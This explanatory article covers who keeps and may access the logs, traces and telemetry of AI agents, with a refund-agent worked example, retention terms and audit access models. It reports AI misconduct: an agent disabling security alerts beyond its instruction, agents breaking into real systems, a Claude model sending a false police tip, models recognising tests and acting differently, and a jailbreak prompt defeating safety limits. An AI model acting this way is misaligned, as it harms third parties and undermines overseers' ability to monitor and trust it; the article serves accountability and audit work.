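# Access to the logs, traces and telemetry of AI systems

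## What do logs, traces and telemetry record?

AI systems leave records of what people asked, what the systems did in response and how the software ran. The companies that build and run the systems hold most of these records. Auditors, regulators, people harmed by a system's actions and, increasingly, other AI systems also seek access to them.

Who may access these records has become a more pressing question as agents have spread. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools such as a web browser, runs in a loop and works out for itself how to carry out a task. An agent can move money or delete a file while nobody is watching, and the record may be the only account of what happened.

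The developer (the "provider" in EU law) builds the model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. One company can be both. The custodian holds the records and can grant or refuse access to them, and the requester asks to see them.

### Basic terms

Telemetry is the data that a running system sends out about itself, in the form of logs, traces and metrics. A log is a time-ordered record of events in the system. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies common formats for telemetry, defines a log entry as a timestamped message that need not belong to any particular request. A span covers one unit of work and has a name, timing data and further fields called attributes. A trace joins the spans of a single task from start to finish, with a root span that covers the whole task. Metrics are numbers added up or averaged over a period, such as the share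 of requests that fail.

The words "log", "trace" and "telemetry" come from ordinary software operations. Work on AI needs two more terms, "transcript" and "chain of thought". A transcript is the full text of one run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where the custodian keeps it, the model's written reasoning. The chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. The meaning of "log" varies. Dubois and colleagues apply it to any record that the use of an AI system generates, so in work on AI evaluation it often means a whole transcript with its timestamps and error codes.

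### A refund, entry by entry

Take an invented case. A shop runs a refund agent, version 3.2, on a language model that it rents from a vendor. A customer emails to say that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent reads the email, instructs a payment company's system to return €40, and replies. A well-kept log of this would have six entries. Each would name the agent and its version, the model version and the party on whose behalf the agent acted (the shop's support desk), and would also hold these fields:

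| | Time | Tool or component | Input | Result | Permission used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Agent software | Ticket 881, refund request | Task opened | Work on support tickets |
| 2 | 10:02:12 | Email tool | Open the message for ticket 881 | Text of the customer's email | Read the support inbox |
| 3 | 10:02:13 | Language model | Shop's instructions, email text | Request to call the payment tool: €40, order 5512 | Shop's account with the vendor |
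| 4 | 10:02:17 | Payment tool | Refund €40 on order 5512 | Success, refund R-77 | Refunds up to €100 |
| 5 | 10:02:18 | Language model | Payment tool's result | Text of a reply | Shop's account with the vendor |
| 6 | 10:02:21 | Email tool | Send the reply | Sent | Send from the support address |

The table is a log. It would become a trace if every entry had a start and end time, a shared trace identifier and a pointer to its parent step, with the whole task as the root span. The transcript would add the full wording of the email, the shop's instructions and the reply. Any chain of thought would be recorded with the model calls. In entry 3, it might include the fact that the order is twelve days old and that the shop accepts returns within thirty days. Metrics would include only figures such as the number of refunds that day and the proportion that failed.

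The shared identifier helps engineers find the cause of a failure. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how engineers run and repair agents, includes the log of a refund system in which several agents divide the work. One agent checks the shop's policy and labels a field "reason" where the next step requires a "refund reason code". The log contains a warning about the mismatch and, 321 milliseconds later, an error from the payment interface, which rejected the request. Both lines carry the same trace identifier, so an engineer can trace the error back to the agent that mislabelled the field.

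That fault produced an error code, but many agent failures do not. Wang and colleagues describe an expenses agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, with every span in the trace marked as successful. In another of their examples, a medical scheduling agent cancels a patient's appointment before securing a new one, against the patient's instructions, and each tool call returns a success code. Similarly, in the lamp case, entry 4 would still read "success" if order 5512 belonged to somebody else, and only a reader with both the email and the payment details could spot the mistake.

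A small experiment in the same survey illustrates what fuller records allow. The researchers built 32 tasks, including order processing, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs, they deliberately altered one decision. An automated checker that received the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results, errors and snapshots of the system's state identified all 72 faulty runs and interrupted none of the 24 clean ones. Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones, and because every set-up used the same records, the experiment does not show how much the records contributed.

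It did show why the final state of a system is a poor substitute for a record of what it did. When the agent could repair its work only after a failed run, 99% of runs ended with the correct result, but half included an unsafe operation, such as changing the wrong order, that no later correction could undo.

### Who holds which part

The table combines records that several companies would hold separately. The vendor receives entries 3 and 5. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a vendor logs the input, output, time, session and account of each model call for a limited period. The vendor cannot see the agent's tools, its surroundings or anything the deployer's software did to the text beforehand. In the lamp case, the vendor would therefore hold the customer's email, because the agent passed it to the model, and the request to pay €40. It would also hold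 the payment tool's response, which the agent passed on in entry 5, but it would have no record of its own that the money moved.

The payment company sees entry 4, a request for €40 with the shop's credentials, but not the email or the reasoning behind the request. The shop, as deployer, comes closest to a full record because it runs the software in the middle. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws the same division, the deployer's logs help explain how a tool affects the agent's behaviour as a whole, while the tool owner's logs give more insight into the effects of the tool itself.

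An outsider often does not know which deployer to ask for records. Someone who receives harassing messages from an agent, or whose website it overloads, can record the messages and network traffic, but Chocron and colleagues point out that these do not identify the model vendor, the session or the account. The vendor has the owner's account on file, but an outside complaint gives it no efficient way to find the right session among all those running at the time.

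Their example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct the agent's actions, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in one of its evaluations. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

The paper proposes a way to link an agent to the account running it at the model vendor. An authorised party, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive string (an invented returns code, say) in something the agent is about to read. The agent passes the text to its model, so the string appears in the vendor's log. The authorised party then gives the vendor the string and a narrow time window, and the vendor searches its log for the matching account. This worked almost perfectly in tests where the deployer did not try to evade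 it.

A hostile deployer could rewrite incoming text to remove odd strings. In that case, the method uses features of the content that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so that removing them also disrupts the agent's work. The whole method depends on a cooperative vendor that still has the log, so it does not work for agents whose models run entirely on the deployer's own machines.

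Linking is much simpler when the parties are willing. Cloudflare runs a gateway that passes requests from applications to model vendors. Its *OpenTelemetry* page describes how a customer can send its own trace identifier with a request, so that the gateway's span joins the customer's trace. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that lets developers send traces from its Claude platform to the monitoring tools they already use. Both features help a deployer complete its own record, but they do not help someone who encounters the agent from outside.

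### What OpenTelemetry standardises

Records from different companies are easier to combine if they use the same names for the same things, so OpenTelemetry publishes standard names, which it calls "semantic conventions". *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out standard fields for the type of operation, the model vendor, the model, the tool and any error. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation it belongs to and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that vendors count to measure use). Under these conventions, the lamp refund would be recorded as an `invoke_agent` span, with two `chat` spans for the model calls and three `execute_tool` spans beneath it.

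The conventions make most of the content "opt-in", meaning that it is recorded only if somebody asks for it. This includes instructions to the model, users' messages, the model's outputs, the details passed to a tool and the tool's result. OpenTelemetry gives cost, regulation and the need for separate access rules as reasons not to capture messages and instructions by default. With the default settings, the shop's trace would show that the refund agent called a payment tool at 10:02:17 and that no error occurred, but not the amount, the order number or any of the email's text. For live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span. A company can then let its engineers see the traces without letting them read customers' messages.

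The published fields for a tool call also don't cover the permission the agent used or the person it acted for. A deployer that wants the last column of the refund table has to add it.

OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are still provisional. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. Practice also varies. Cloudflare says its exported fields follow the conventions, but it names the vendor field `gen_ai.model.provider` instead of `gen_ai.provider.name`, and its spans include prompts and responses.

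Each framework for building agents also needs its own code to produce the spans. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents do much of the work of writing this code, and engineers review the plan and the code.

### What agent logs leave out

The gaps in the conventions also appear in agent logs generally. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared sixteen approaches to logging. Most of the approaches record individual model and tool calls well, but fewer record the links between agents, the reasoning behind an action, or the permissions that governed it. This is largely because software can observe a tool call as it happens, whereas reasoning and permissions are logged only if a developer has set up the system to expose them.

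Nobody can fully restore these things later. The survey describes a tool, Watson, that reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is an inference rather than something the agent wrote.

Security researchers have paid little attention to auditability. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 papers, most of them on agent security. None of the ten benchmarks among them tests whether an audit record is complete, and only four of the twelve defences address auditability even in part.

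### Who asks for the records, and why

Chan and colleagues made the early case for keeping such records. They argued that governing agents requires "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They proposed three ways to get it: activity logs, identifiers that link actions to the agent that took them, and real-time monitoring. Logs would let investigators trace a harm to its source and let researchers study effects that emerge slowly or only across many agents. The paper did not call for immediate adoption. If agents come to act for people in most areas of life, their logs would record much of what those people do, and a government or a deployer could use them for surveillance. Chan and colleagues therefore wanted the amount of logging to rise with the risk of the activity, and each reader to get only the access needed for a legitimate purpose.

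The minimum set of records needed depends on who is reading them and why. An engineer debugging the refund agent needs the failed or slow step and usually little else. An outside auditor checking whether the agent handles refunds properly in general needs a fair sample of cases and some assurance that nobody has removed the awkward ones. A tamper-evident log, in which a reader can detect later changes, helps provide that assurance. A regulator enforcing a rule has to establish who was responsible, and may need names that the auditor could do without. Someone investigating a single wrong payment needs every record of that task from the vendor, the shop and the payment company.

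Automated monitoring needs the most data, since it may cover every run. It relies on what Dubois and colleagues call scanners, which are automated methods that search records for a pattern. A scanner either matches words or gives a language model instructions about what to look for, in which case an AI system reads the records. Scanners can search stored transcripts. They can also check an agent's activity as it happens, and the custodian then doesn't need to keep a log.

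## What are direct, indirect and hybrid access?

An outside requester needs an arrangement with the company that holds the records (the custodian) before reading them. There are three broad kinds. Under direct access, the requester searches the original records and chooses what to read. Under indirect access, the custodian or another party selects or summarises records for the requester, or answers questions about them, and the requester never searches the records. Hybrid access combines the two, typically by having the custodian keep the records but run the requester's own query on them.

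Five questions separate the three in practice:

| | Direct | Indirect | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records? | The custodian, though the requester may get a copy | The custodian | The custodian or a trusted third party |
| Who chooses what to look at? | The requester | The custodian | The requester, within agreed limits |
| Who runs the search? | The requester | The custodian | The custodian or the third party |
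| What leaves the building? | Notes and findings, sometimes a copy of the records | A report, a reply or an extract | Usually counts, categories or the third party's findings |
| Who may publish? | Depends on the contract | Usually the custodian, which decides what to release | Depends on the contract |

The type of access depends mainly on who chooses the records and who searches them. If a company picks 200 transcripts and an auditor reads them all in full, the access is still indirect, because the auditor can't know what the other transcripts contain. If the auditor picks 200 session numbers at random and the company has to hand over those sessions in full, the access is hybrid. The company still retrieves the files, but it can't leave out unfavorable ones without the auditor noticing.

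The right to publish is separate from the type of access. A researcher who has seen only percentages may be freer to publish than an assessor who has read everything but signed an agreement that lets the company remove passages. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with four companies on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and lists "more direct access" and "more editorial independence" as separate improvements on earlier evaluations. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the American civil liberties group the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that companies may vet researchers but should not have final approval of what they publish.

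### Common forms

One form of direct access is a live read-only feed. The requester has an account on the company's monitoring system and can search it and watch new entries arrive, but cannot change anything. Another form is working on site at the company. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

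Both forms leave the records where they are. A requester who takes a copy away can work more slowly and try more methods, but the custodian has little control over who else reads it. Direct access can also be limited, because the custodian still decides which databases the requester's account can open.

Users can bypass the custodian by giving researchers copies of their own conversations. Nicholas describes WildChat, a project that offered free use of OpenAI models to people who agreed to share their chats. Researchers could read these chats directly, and found that a publicly available prompt defeated the model's safety limits in 70% of attempts. But people who volunteer their chats may differ from other users, so these chats are a poor guide to how common a problem is overall.

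Indirect access is usually a written report, a reply to questions or a selected extract. A company can build a report around outsiders' questions. After news of bad medical advice, for instance, health officials might ask how often people use a chatbot to diagnose a particular disease. The company can also group its conversations by topic and publish the most common topics. Either way, it has to decide which conversations to count. Nicholas points out that someone who asks about the disease may be ill, curious or testing the chatbot after reading the news.

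A reply can give less detail than a report. OpenAI answered two members of the US House of Representatives after the Hugging Face intrusion but declined to provide the logs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). An extract contains original records, but someone else has selected them and may already have assessed them. Dubois and colleagues note that logs can include scores from earlier analyses.

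In one hybrid form, the requester writes a query and the custodian runs it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside institutions each studied about 250,000 conversations by asking their own questions through Anthropic's tool. They received only categories and percentages. In another form, a trusted third party reads the records and reports to the requester. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends a similar arrangement, in which policymakers create an independently mediated access programme for researchers.

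### Where the terms come from

These are working definitions. No published source seems to apply the three-way division to logs, and people who work on access use the terms differently. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, brought together about 40 experts to discuss access for outside evaluators. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that access still has no shared operational definition.

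The closest forerunner, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), concerns audits in general. It separates direct assessment from indirect verification, a distinction loosely adapted from financial auditing. In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the system. In an indirect verification, the company tests its own system and submits the evidence, and the auditor judges whether the company did the work properly. Auditors can also combine the two "in a hybrid manner".

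Lam and colleagues, from the auditing firm BABL AI, built their procedure on indirect verification. The auditor first learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews. The company then submits documents, which the auditor compares with a published list of criteria to form a preliminary opinion. Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for example by examining official communication logs or watching the company repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a report stating whether the system met each criterion, and the system receives a certificate showing whether it passed.

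The firm used this procedure for audits under a New York City law that requires an independent bias check of automated hiring tools. The audited company calculates how often the tool selects people from different groups, and the auditor reviews the choices behind the figures, such as whether to count interviews or hires. The auditor also reads the company's own risk assessment, which might reveal that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. An auditor who saw only the selection rates could miss this.

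The framework doesn't apply exactly to logs. It classifies assessments by who performs the test, so an auditor who tests a model through a restricted interface still performs a direct assessment. With logs, the equivalent case is a requester whose query the custodian runs, which is hybrid access.

Nicholas applies a similar split to chat logs, suggesting that companies could share them directly, "or indirectly by running queries on behalf of researchers". In the three-way division, such queries count as hybrid access if the researcher designs them, because the researcher then has much more control than someone who receives a finished report.

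An independent report on the UK government website about researchers' access to data from online services uses "direct access model" in another sense. Under that model, services would accredit researchers and handle the data themselves, and a regulator would enforce their duty to do so. "Direct" seems to mean that researchers deal with the service without an intermediary. They could still receive only an extract of the data.

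### Access to the model is a separate matter

Much of the published work on auditors' access concerns the model rather than its records. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual terms. Black-box access lets an evaluator query the system and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further.

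Neither kind of access provides the other. An evaluator with white-box access can find out whether an agent would delete a customer's files under certain conditions, but not whether it has already done so. An investigator with the logs can find that out without prompting the model. Some questions need both kinds of access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts who investigate serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data.

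*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what a company can open to auditors. It puts querying the model and inspecting its weights (the numbers that training produces) under "system access", and system logs and the dashboards that staff use to watch the model in production under "system information". The list also includes approval emails, request tickets and letters from outsiders who raised concerns, which could help an auditor work out why nobody acted on a warning in the logs.

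The chain of thought falls under both direct and indirect access. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with black-box access sometimes receive it along with the model's outputs, and in a deployed system it can also be part of the transcript.

Charnock and colleagues separate three aspects of an evaluator's position: access to the model, information about it and time. Some evaluators have had no access before release and others more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper combines model access and information into three levels:

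- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which may suit a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is much more capable than the last.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a release that depends on the results of the evaluation.

These levels describe tests for dangerous capabilities, so even an evaluator at AL3 might not be allowed to read customers' sessions. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) takes a security perspective and sets out an "access–risk matrix" for outside evaluators.

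*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that the debate over model access overlooks how much data and computing power an auditor needs. With more of both, an auditor can test more widely and be more confident in the findings. Similarly, the amount of log data a requester can read limits how precisely they can measure a problem.

### An example with one million sessions

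Suppose a company's agent handled 1,000,000 sessions last month and deleted something without authorisation in 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. Nobody knows this figure, and a regulator wants to estimate it.

With indirect access, the regulator asks the company for the rate. The company searches its logs for words such as "delete" and "remove", checks the results, finds 600 of the 1,000 cases and reports a rate of 0.06%. The company is honest, but its search misses the other 400 deletions because they went through tools whose log entries use different words. An auditor who watched the company repeat the search, as in Lam and colleagues' procedure, would see the same 600 cases. To find the rest, the auditor would have to question the list of words.

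With direct access, the regulator reads a random 10,000 sessions and can expect to find about 10 unauthorised deletions. If it finds exactly 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.05% to 0.18%, or roughly 500 to 1,800 sessions in the month. That range includes the company's figure of 0.06%, so the regulator cannot prove the company wrong from the count alone. It could if it found 100 in 100,000 sessions, because the interval would then be about 0.08% to 0.12%. But at three minutes a session, reading 100,000 sessions takes 5,000 hours, compared with 500 hours for 10,000.

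The regulator can use the smaller sample with less effort by running the company's list of words on the 10 cases it found. On average, the list will miss four of them, and the chance that it catches all 10 is below 1%. A single miss proves that the company's search was incomplete, and the missed session contains a word to add to the list. This test is possible only because the regulator has read sessions that the company did not select.

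Reading a random sample is much less useful for finding rare events. If a different fault occurred in only 50 of the million sessions, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them.

With hybrid access, the regulator writes a scanner and the company runs it on every session. Suppose 1,000 of a million sessions are real cases, and the scanner catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other sessions. About 85% of its 5,895 flags would be wrong. Anyone who counted every flag as a real case would report a rate of 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate of 0.1%.

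Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the flagged sessions. If a reader checks 500 at random and finds 76 real deletions, the regulator can estimate that the scanner caught about 900, with a 95% interval of roughly 730 to 1,100. That range is narrower than the one the regulator got from reading 10,000 random sessions, and it takes a twentieth as many sessions to produce. But the estimate leaves out the 100 deletions that the scanner missed. These are among more than 994,000 unflagged sessions, and a reader would have to read about 10,000 of those to find one.

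*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a protocol for auditing AI agents that would require auditors to report two figures together or not at all: sensitivity, the share of real cases that a method catches, and specificity, the share of clean cases that it leaves unflagged. The scanner in the example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, but most of its flags are wrong because unauthorised deletions are so rare.

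A hybrid arrangement that releases only totals doesn't allow this check. In Anthropic's pilot, a badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and the errors were hard to catch because no one could read the conversations. The regulator in the example would need permission to read a few hundred sessions, or a third party to read them for it.

### Arguments for and against each arrangement

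The main argument for direct access is that the requester doesn't depend on the custodian's choice of words, definitions or examples. Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification but accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, in which an auditor approves whatever the company submits.

Direct access also allows unplanned discoveries. When a dangerous trend spreads on social media, journalists and doctors can see it. Nicholas points out that the public would have trouble finding out if a chatbot recommended something equally dangerous in private conversations whose logs only the company could read. Someone who reads sessions at random can notice a problem that no one has thought to write a query for, if it is common enough to turn up.

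The main objection to access is that records can leak. Charnock and colleagues discuss a similar risk for model access, where an evaluator might expose trade secrets or carry knowledge from one client to another. They think companies can manage most of the risk with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms.

Logs raise a harder problem because many of the secrets in them belong to users. A company can agree to show an auditor its own designs, but its customers have not agreed to let the auditor read their medical questions. Nicholas notes that logs are also valuable to competitors. Researchers in Berkeley spent about $300 training a model on 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, and estimated its quality at about 90% of ChatGPT's.

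Giving an evaluator access to the records also takes up company staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle the evaluator's requests and following common standards so that each contract needs less negotiation.

Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who carry out a test may lack the distance to judge how rigorous it was, so the company should run the test and the auditor should review it. This argument is weaker for logs, because a requester who searches a company's records is examining the company's conduct, and someone else can repeat the search if the requester publishes the method. The argument is stronger when an assessor spends a long time inside a company, because the assessor may help design the monitoring and then have to judge it.

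*Outsider Oversight* (2022) compared audit systems in several other industries and found that all of them gave auditors some access to confidential information, such as by letting them enter a site or see financial statements. Only a minority required auditors to rotate between organisations, so most systems rely on other safeguards to keep auditors independent.

Indirect access is cheaper for the requester and exposes the data of fewer people. The custodian may also understand the records better than the requester does. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that deployers know best which risks matter in their business and what counts as a failure. For example, an outsider might not be able to tell from the full transcript whether a shop's agent was allowed to refund an order without a photograph of the damage, but the shop would know.

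But the custodian may have little reason to look closely. The same paper explains why log analysis has not become standard practice: doing it well takes time and money, and nobody is held accountable for skipping it. It proposes gated access to transcripts for independent evaluators. Experience with voluntary reports supports the concern about incentives. When Nicholas reviewed them in August 2024, Microsoft was the only company to have published a transparency report under the governments' voluntary AI commitments, and it consisted largely of marketing language and statistics without context.

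Hybrid access keeps the records in place but lets the requester set the question. The requester must therefore know what to ask. For example, a scanner for unauthorised deletions won't find an agent that invents refund codes. The custodian also learns what the requester is looking for, which matters most when the same test will be used again. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined, which builds tools for such research, used secure enclaves (protected computing environments) to let researchers bring their own datasets to an AI system. The paper argues that this could stop companies from training their models on an auditor's test questions. It adds that future set-ups could also guard against companies deleting their logs before an audit. Such deletion would defeat direct access as well.

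Another weakness arises when the custodian's own AI reads the records. In Anthropic's pilot, Claude answered the researchers' questions about conversations with Claude. A model that doesn't recognise a kind of mistake when it makes one may well miss it in a transcript too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* models this problem for auditors that share a "substrate", such as the same vendor or tool. Adding more of these auditors reduces the chance of missing a fault, but never below a certain floor. An auditor on a different substrate can do better, though in practice it will probably share some of the same blind spots.

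A trusted third party can remove some of these weaknesses, because it can read the original sessions and use its own tools. The requester must then trust the third party as well as the records. The protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* includes questions about who pays for, hosts and can instruct each party. Outsiders would check the answers against contracts and payment records. If the custodian pays the third party and can end the contract, the requester may have little more than indirect access.

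## What do developers and deployers keep and see?

Every form of access depends on what the custodian has kept. When a shop rents a model, the vendor decides how long to keep its copy of each request, and the shop decides what its own software records.

### Default retention periods

Model vendors log requests mainly to detect misuse. An abuse-monitoring log typically contains the prompt, the response and the results of automated safety checks. In mid-2025, the published terms of four large vendors set these defaults for developers:

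| Service | Default | What the customer could change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | With OpenAI's approval, keep content out of the logs |
| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, or up to two years if flagged as a breach of the usage policy | Agree zero data retention with Anthropic |
| Google Gemini API | Prompts and outputs for 55 days | Apply for an exemption on Google's separate cloud platform, Vertex AI |
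| Amazon Bedrock | No stored prompts or responses | Turn on a log in the customer's own account |

Vendors revise these terms. Later in 2025, for example, Anthropic began keeping consumer chats for five years instead of 30 days if the user let it train models on them. An investigator therefore needs the terms that applied on the day of the event.

Under zero data retention, the vendor processes a request and returns the answer without storing the content afterwards. The vendor may still keep some data. Under its 2025 terms, Anthropic could keep the results of its safety classifiers, and OpenAI excluded from zero data retention any features that must store data to work, such as file uploads.

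Vendors use "audit log" to mean a separate record of what people did with the customer's account, such as logging in, creating an access key or changing a setting. It generally leaves out prompts and responses. At OpenAI, the account owner had to turn it on. If the shop with the refund agent never did so, it may be unable to find out who created the key the agent used.

The technology for keeping records is more widespread than its use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use, based on evidence from four vendors. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major vendor already had the underlying technology in commercial service. The ratings measure only whether the technology is available, and they cover only commercial services, not open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Ansari also considered different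 adversaries and found that this readiness held only when the deployer cooperated and users had low to medium capability. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable deployer backed by a state.

### When the record no longer exists

A right of access cannot recover a record that nobody kept. Suppose the customer with the broken lamp disputes the refund after 45 days, but the vendor deletes its logs after 30. The vendor no longer has its copies of the two model calls. If the shop kept OpenTelemetry's default settings, its trace never included the email or the amount. The payment company can confirm that it paid €40, but nobody, whatever their powers, can establish why the agent requested that sum.

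A law can set a minimum retention period in advance, and a court can order a company to stop deleting what it still has. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because it had stored nothing of theirs to preserve.

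### What a deployer can export

A deployer needs the vendor's log less than an outsider does, because each prompt and response passes through the deployer's own software. The deployer can therefore save its own copy, even under zero data retention. Vendors also supply usage and cost figures, the account's audit log and, for workplace chat products, an interface that lets employers export employees' conversations.

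The export usually leaves out the full chain of thought. In 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models gave developers at most a summary and a count of the reasoning tokens, which the developer paid for. When OpenAI introduced the first of these models in 2024, it gave competition as one reason for hiding the text. It also wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable to users. In the lamp case, the shop might therefore see a one-line summary about the returns period while the vendor held several paragraphs of reasoning.

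Deployers also see little of the vendor's safety filters. A blocked request produces a refusal or an error, generally without the classifier's score, and the deployer may never learn that the vendor flagged a request for later review. Practice varies, though, and Microsoft's Azure service included a severity label for categories such as violence with each response. An auditor who relies on the deployer's records has the same gaps, and has to ask the vendor whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

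### How developers study production records

Developers use records from live systems to check whether their tests predict real behaviour. In a post on how it measures alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), OpenAI describes taking users' conversations with one model, removing identifying details and asking other models to continue from the same point. This lets it compare models on the same real tasks.

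Agents are harder to re-run, because a new model may call a tool that the original one did not, and the log then has no reply to return. OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the reply, based on a snapshot of the code the agent was working on and the recorded calls and responses. This lets the replay continue, but the simulated replies can be inconsistent, and a capable model may notice and conclude that it is being tested.

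*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) measured how far six models' decisions in a safety test of whether an agent respects warnings differed from comparable decisions in real use. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

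All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave well only during tests. Infobae reports that in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to what a model thought the test was for. Agents that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated the genuine warning as a trick. Other differences between the runs could explain that result, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference,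 but telling it the right purpose raised the success rate sharply and telling it the wrong one lowered it sharply.

The test and production cases matched only roughly, and six models are a small sample. Even so, an outside evaluator with access only to the models would have underestimated how often they respected warnings, and could not have discovered the error. The test was still useful for comparing models, since OpenAI found that models that scored better on it also tended to do better in production.

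OpenAI also monitors its own staff's use of agents. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers' work may not resemble other people's, that its monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, the records don't show what the agent would have done next. Conversations under zero data retention presumably never enter studies based on such records, which would leave out some of the customers with the most sensitive work.

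### A false tip found after 72 days

A company can hold a complete record for months without knowing what is in it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police form to send a false tip about an unsolved murder.

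The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out using forms. The tip mentioned "someone matching the description". The page contained no description, according to volny.centrum.cz's Czech report *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii*. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

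According to the police statement, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic told police it had discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic notified the police nine days after that, on 7 October. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* dates the notification to 8 October, which the police say is the day they met with Anthropic.

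This was Anthropic's own test, so user privacy does not explain the delay. Anthropic did review its transcripts, starting on 23 July, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. That was five days after the tip and two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains that Anthropic's review began with about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems, but it missed a separate batch of transcripts. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the fourth case dated from January and that Anthropic found it only in August. According to ITmedia, Anthropic extended the review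 only afterwards to tests that were meant to use live websites, and to internal use and training.

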